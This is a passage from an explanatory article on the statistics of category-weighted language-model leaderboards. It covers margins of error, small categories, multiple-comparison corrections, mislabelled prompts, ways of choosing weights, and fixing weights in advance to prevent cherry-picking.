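| Category-weighted | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 53.0 | 54.6 | −1.6 ± 2.1 |
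| Target mix | 35% | 40% | 10% | 5% | 10% | 56.9 | 54.1 | 2.8 ± 2.5 |

B is clearly ahead on the item-weighted average, and A on the target mix. With equal category weights, the difference is too small to tell which model is ahead.

The standard error of each lead comes from the earlier formula for a weighted total, $\sqrt{\sum_c w_c^2\,\sigma_c^2/n_c}$, where $\sigma_c$ is now the standard deviation of a category's paired differences, here 45 points. For the target mix, the standard error is 1.26 points. Writing and general questions account for 90% of the sum under the square root, and the 600 maths prompts for less than 1%. An evaluator who wants a more precise estimate of the target-mix total should therefore add writing and general prompts.

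If the other categories keep their target proportions, A leads by an average of 3.7 points on the non-maths prompts. The crossover share for maths is then 3.7 / (3.7 + 14), or 21%. This figure also has a wide margin of error. A is clearly ahead when maths makes up less than about 7% of the prompts, and B is clearly ahead when it makes up more than about 33%. Between those shares, the results don't show which model is better overall.

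The maths row combines correctness with preference, so the report should also give the two separately. Suppose 400 of the 600 maths prompts have a definite answer. A is right on 68% of them and B on 82%, which gives B a lead of 14 ± 5.2 points. On the 240 prompts that both models answer correctly, a judge prefers A's answer 58% of the time (± 5.7 points), counting ties as half. A company that relies on the final answer should therefore choose B for maths, although A may explain a correct solution better.

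### Small categories

AlpacaEval has only about 24 maths prompts. If a model wins half of them, the standard error is about 10 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval for its maths win rate runs from about 30% to 70%.

Before running a test, an evaluator can work out how many prompts a category needs. In a simplified form of Miller's formula, the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of $\delta$ points is

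$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{s_d^2}{\delta^2}$$

With the sample report's standard deviation of 45, detecting a 5-point gap takes about 635 prompts. A category with only 24 prompts can reliably detect a gap only if it is about 26 points or larger.

Having each model answer every prompt several times also helps, because it averages out the luck in a single answer. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, collecting ten answers to each instead of one reduces the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5. But it can't make up for a poor choice of questions, since ten answers to each of AlpacaEval's 24 maths prompts would still cover only 24 problems.

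The usual error formula is also unreliable for small samples. If a model wins all 24 comparisons, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the model could never lose. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that such error bars are usually far too small when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions. They recommend other methods, including Bayesian ones. For this model, a Bayesian interval that initially treats every win rate as equally likely would run from 86% to almost 100%.

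*Who Defines "Best"?* describes a trial in which ten people ranked models by categories they chose. One saw that the model Kimi had won all its comparisons in a maths education category, but dismissed the result because the sample was small. Another added related categories until there was enough evidence for a win rate.

The simplest way to pool categories is to merge them. A report could combine maths with logic puzzles, for example, but this could hide a difference between the two, as BenchHub's broad science category nearly hid Llama 3 70B's weakness in maths.

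Smoothing keeps the categories separate but pulls uncertain scores towards an average. *Who Defines "Best"?* smooths its win rates with a Beta-Binomial model, which in effect adds imaginary wins and losses to each model's record. If ten of each are added, a model that won 9 of 10 comparisons gets (9 + 10) / (10 + 20), or 63%, while one that won 180 of 200 gets 86%. A model that is unusually strong in one category but has few votes there will seem closer to average than it is, so a report should also print the raw counts.

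### Many comparisons at once

The more categories a report has, the more likely at least one is to show a false result by chance. If A and B were equally good at everything, at least one of the five category leads would exceed its margin of error in 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, of such reports.

Comparing many models raises the same problem. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions. Testing all six pairs at a 5% significance threshold produced at least one false difference in 19% of runs. Dividing the threshold by the number of tests (the Bonferroni correction) reduced this to 4%.

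Mandujano Reyes then compared six small open models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Five of the 15 pairs of models differed significantly before correction, but only three did afterwards. One of those three was so close to the threshold that its difference was not significant under a second, equally reasonable method.

Holm's correction limits false results equally well and misses fewer real differences. Each *p*-value is the chance of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two models were equally good. The evaluator sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest. The smallest must be below 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next below 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until one fails. In the sample report, the maths and writing leads pass easily. The lead on general questions fails because its *p*-value is 0.18 and the threshold is 0.017.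 The number of tests must include every category the evaluator examined, even those left out of the published table.

Existing software can do all of this. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that applies decades-old methods of this kind to the output of common evaluation programs.

### Wrong and overlapping labels

The errors discussed so far assume that every prompt is in the right category. In 2024, Chatbot Arena tested its creative writing classifier, a Llama model, against labels from GPT-4o-mini. As mentioned earlier, only two-thirds of the prompts it labelled as creative writing belonged there, a precision of 66.7%. Its recall was 96.6%, so it found nearly all the prompts that did belong. Dividing recall by precision gives the number of labelled prompts relative to the true number:

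$$\frac{0.966}{0.667} \approx 1.45$$

The category was therefore about 45% too large. The classifier's overall accuracy was still 96.1%, because most prompts are plainly not creative writing and are easy to label. Together, the three figures imply that about 7.6% of the test prompts belonged to the category and that the classifier labelled about 11% as creative writing.

Mislabelled prompts distort both the mix and the category score. If a model leads by 12 points on real creative writing prompts, but a third of the prompts with that label are mislabelled and it ties on those, its measured lead is 8 points. Precision also falls as a category becomes rarer, because there are more prompts from other categories that can be mislabelled as belonging to it. With the same error rates and a true share of 3%, fewer than half of the prompts labelled creative writing would be creative writing. For a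 small maths category, a report should therefore give precision and recall from a hand-checked sample of its own prompts.

Arena's program for labelling coding prompts looked for code blocks and programming terms in the answers as well as the prompt, so it could label a maths problem as coding if a model solved it with a Python script. Labelling prompts before any model has answered them avoids this.

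When labels overlap, averaging category scores gives some prompts extra weight, even if every label is correct. Suppose 40 prompts are only maths, 40 are only coding and 20 are both. Each category then has 60 prompts, and the average counts the 20 shared prompts twice.

The overlap also makes it hard to combine category ranks. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) presents a method that first finds an interval for each model's rank on each task by counting clearly better and clearly worse models, with Holm's correction. It then sorts the lower and upper ends of these intervals across tasks and discards the most extreme ones. The remaining range predicts the model's rank on a new task of the same kind.

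The method assumes the tasks are independent. If the same prompt counts as maths, coding and hard, one lucky vote can raise a model's rank in all three categories, and the agreement between them will look like three separate pieces of evidence. Neuhof and Benjamini ranked 45 models overall on Arena's 2025 votes but, for this reason, did not combine the category ranks. Even the overall ranks had wide intervals. MiniMax-M1, for example, ranked 19th, with an interval from 11th to 24th.

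The simplest solution is to give each prompt one main category for calculating totals and use any other tags only to describe it. Someone then has to decide whether a statistics exercise in Python is maths or coding. An evaluator could instead treat every combination of tags as its own category, but Arena's ten tags allow 1,024 combinations, most of which would have hardly any prompts.

### Ways of choosing the weights

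Some evaluators weight categories by how important they consider them. The reasoning section of RewardBench has 447 pairs of maths answers and 984 pairs of code answers. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, wanted maths and coding to count equally, so they gave each maths pair 2.2 times the weight of a coding pair. They gave equal weight to the four main sections, including reasoning, and half as much to a fifth, a collection of older test sets they considered noisy and poorly defined. Maths therefore makes up 11% of the total score.

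Slightly different category weights would have changed some ranks. The reward models Eurus-RM-7B and Starling-RM-34B scored 81.6 and 81.4 overall. Eurus scored 8.4 points higher on hard chat prompts but lower on safety and reasoning, so a few more percentage points of weight on reasoning would have put Starling ahead.

The effect of equal category weights depends on how finely the evaluator divides the prompts. Splitting maths into algebra and geometry doubles its weight. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, address the same problem for collections of benchmarks. They use a language model to measure how similar the benchmarks' descriptions are, and reduce the weight of any benchmark that closely resembles many others. With three nearly identical maths tests and one writing test, equal weights would give maths 75% of the total, while this method would give it about 50%.

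Lin and Lin's method limits how much anyone can change a ranking by adding near-duplicate benchmarks. When they added copies of existing benchmarks, models moved by an average of 0.63 places under their method and 1.95 under equal weights. However, the method's rankings predicted results on unseen benchmarks no better than equally weighted rankings did.

It can also go wrong when results are missing. In the example above, each maths test has a third of the writing test's weight. If a developer published only one of the three maths results, maths would count for 25% instead of 50%. Lin and Lin solve this by calculating the weights separately for each model, from the benchmarks it has results for.

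A third approach lets users choose the mix of categories. With the tool from *Who Defines "Best"?*, a user picks categories from a tree of topics, can double the weight of some, and sees the ranking change immediately. The user can also open example prompts to check what a category contains. One participant, looking for a maths tutor, kept the school and early university topics and excluded advanced ones. They saw that a MiniMax model was poor at comparing decimals, but considered this minor because students could do it themselves. Another participant, who had considered Claude Opus the best model, found that Gemini Pro did better in the chosen categories.

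The trial had only ten participants, in 45-minute sessions, and the researchers didn't check whether anyone chose a better model as a result. They also warn that users may set weights that reflect narrow aims or a poor understanding of their own needs. The tool offers only win rates, because Arena's data contain only votes, but the researchers suggest letting users choose correctness instead for maths.

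Survey researchers have long used post-stratification to correct a similar problem. If a poll reaches too many pensioners, the pollster weights each age group's answers to match its share of the population. The target-mix total in the sample report uses the same calculation. Huang (2026) applies it to AI agents in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* and adds several checks before declaring a winner.

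The evaluator first checks that every model has results in every category with a positive target weight, because weighting cannot make up for missing results. The gap between models on the target mix must then exceed both its margin of error and the smallest difference that matters, which Huang sets at 2 percentage points. Finally, the evaluator checks whether changing the mix reversed the ranking or clearly moved the gap by more than 2 points.

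Huang tried this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, using a target mix that gave each project equal weight. Of the 45 pairs among the top ten agents, 5 had a stable winner, 1 had a winner that depended on the mix, and 39 were too close to call. After correction for the number of pairs, none had a clear winner.

Huang also calculates the smallest change in the weights that would erase a lead. In the sample report, the smallest change that would erase A's 2.8-point lead moves weight from writing, where A leads by 8 points, to maths, where it trails by 14. Each percentage point moved reduces A's lead by 0.22 points, so moving 12.7 percentage points would bring the models level. Maths would then make up about 18% of the mix, slightly less than the 21% crossover share, because all of its extra weight comes from A's best category.

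### Predicting a ranking for each prompt

Prompt-to-Leaderboard, the method by Frick and colleagues, predicts each chatbot's strength on any given prompt and can therefore rank models for a particular use without categories. The researchers built it from small language models, replacing the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a Bradley–Terry strength for each chatbot. The trained network can rank the chatbots for prompts nobody has voted on, so a company needs only a sample of its own prompts.

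This needs far less data than a separate ranking for each category. Frick and colleagues estimate that a stable SQL ranking would take 3,000 to 5,000 votes on SQL prompts. Because SQL is rare on Arena, this would require around a million votes in all.

They also tested the method on live traffic. In January 2025 they entered a router on Arena that sent each prompt to whichever of 34 models the network ranked highest for it. The best version took first place with a score of 1,389, 25 points above the strongest single model available to it. The router could only have outscored all of those models if they had different strengths and the network could partly predict them. A larger version of the router often chose OpenAI's o1 for maths prompts and an experimental Gemini model for creative ones.

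If voters overlook wrong maths answers, the network will learn to predict their mistaken votes. It also can't rank a chatbot released after its training, and a company whose prompts are unlike Arena's has less reason to trust the result. A company could use the method to shortlist a few models and then test those on its own prompts.

### Are fine categories just noise?

Neuhof and Benjamini ranked 15 language models on each of MMLU's 57 subjects, with at least 100 questions per subject. In high school macroeconomics, the models fell into distinct groups. In abstract algebra, the rank intervals overlapped almost completely, so the test couldn't separate the models.

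Category scores are still worth publishing when small categories are noisy. The router's success is good evidence that real differences exist between individual prompts, even where a category has too few votes to measure them. A buyer who sees a wide interval in the maths row also learns that the test doesn't establish which model is better at maths. An overall score with a narrow interval would hide that uncertainty.

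### One number for a buyer

A buyer who has to choose one model may still want one number. The target-mix total provides it, provided that the buyer's use resembles the target. For other buyers, the evaluator can publish the lead under several plausible mixes. Here are A's leads in the sample report for the declared target and three other invented uses:

| Use | Writing | General | Coding | Maths | Reasoning | A's lead |
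|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared target | 35% | 40% | 10% | 5% | 10% | 2.8 ± 2.5 |
| Office work | 60% | 25% | 5% | 2% | 8% | 4.9 ± 2.9 |
| Software team | 10% | 20% | 50% | 10% | 10% | −0.9 ± 2.5 |
| Student help | 30% | 25% | 5% | 30% | 10% | −1.5 ± 2.1 |

A's lead ranges from −1.5 to 4.9 points, depending on the mix. An office should choose A, while a software team could reasonably choose by price. For student help, neither model is clearly ahead overall, but B's large lead in maths could justify choosing it if wrong answers would do more harm than dull prose. If A led under every plausible mix, the buyer could ignore the mix.

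### Fixing the weights in advance

Category scores also make it easier to present a model as better than it is. Suppose a developer tests a new model against an equally good rival in 20 independent categories, and the new model has a 2.5% chance of a significant lead in each. The chance that it leads significantly in at least one is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. If it does, the developer can put that category in the announcement.

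This can happen without any intention to mislead. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) gives an example from embedding models, which convert text into numbers for search and similar tasks. A public leaderboard lets developers submit their own instructions for these models. In a simulation, giving one model its best instructions while the others kept the defaults noticeably changed the ranking. A developer who tries several category mixes and reports the most favourable one could change the ranking in a chat evaluation in the same way.

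The remedy is to publish the categories, labelling rules, weights and smallest meaningful gap before anyone sees the results. Some later changes are still acceptable. Neuhof and Benjamini point out that an evaluator may select tasks at any stage based on subject knowledge, for example by keeping only maths because the product is a maths tutor. But if the results suggest a category, the evaluator needs separate data to test it. The evaluator could choose the category using half of the prompts and report the scores from the other half.

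Even if the weights are fixed early, a developer who already knows that a model is good at maths can declare a maths-heavy target mix. Publishing a range of totals makes this harder, because readers can see how the model does under other mixes. If the evaluator also releases the score and category of every prompt, a buyer can calculate the total, with its margin of error, for any mix.
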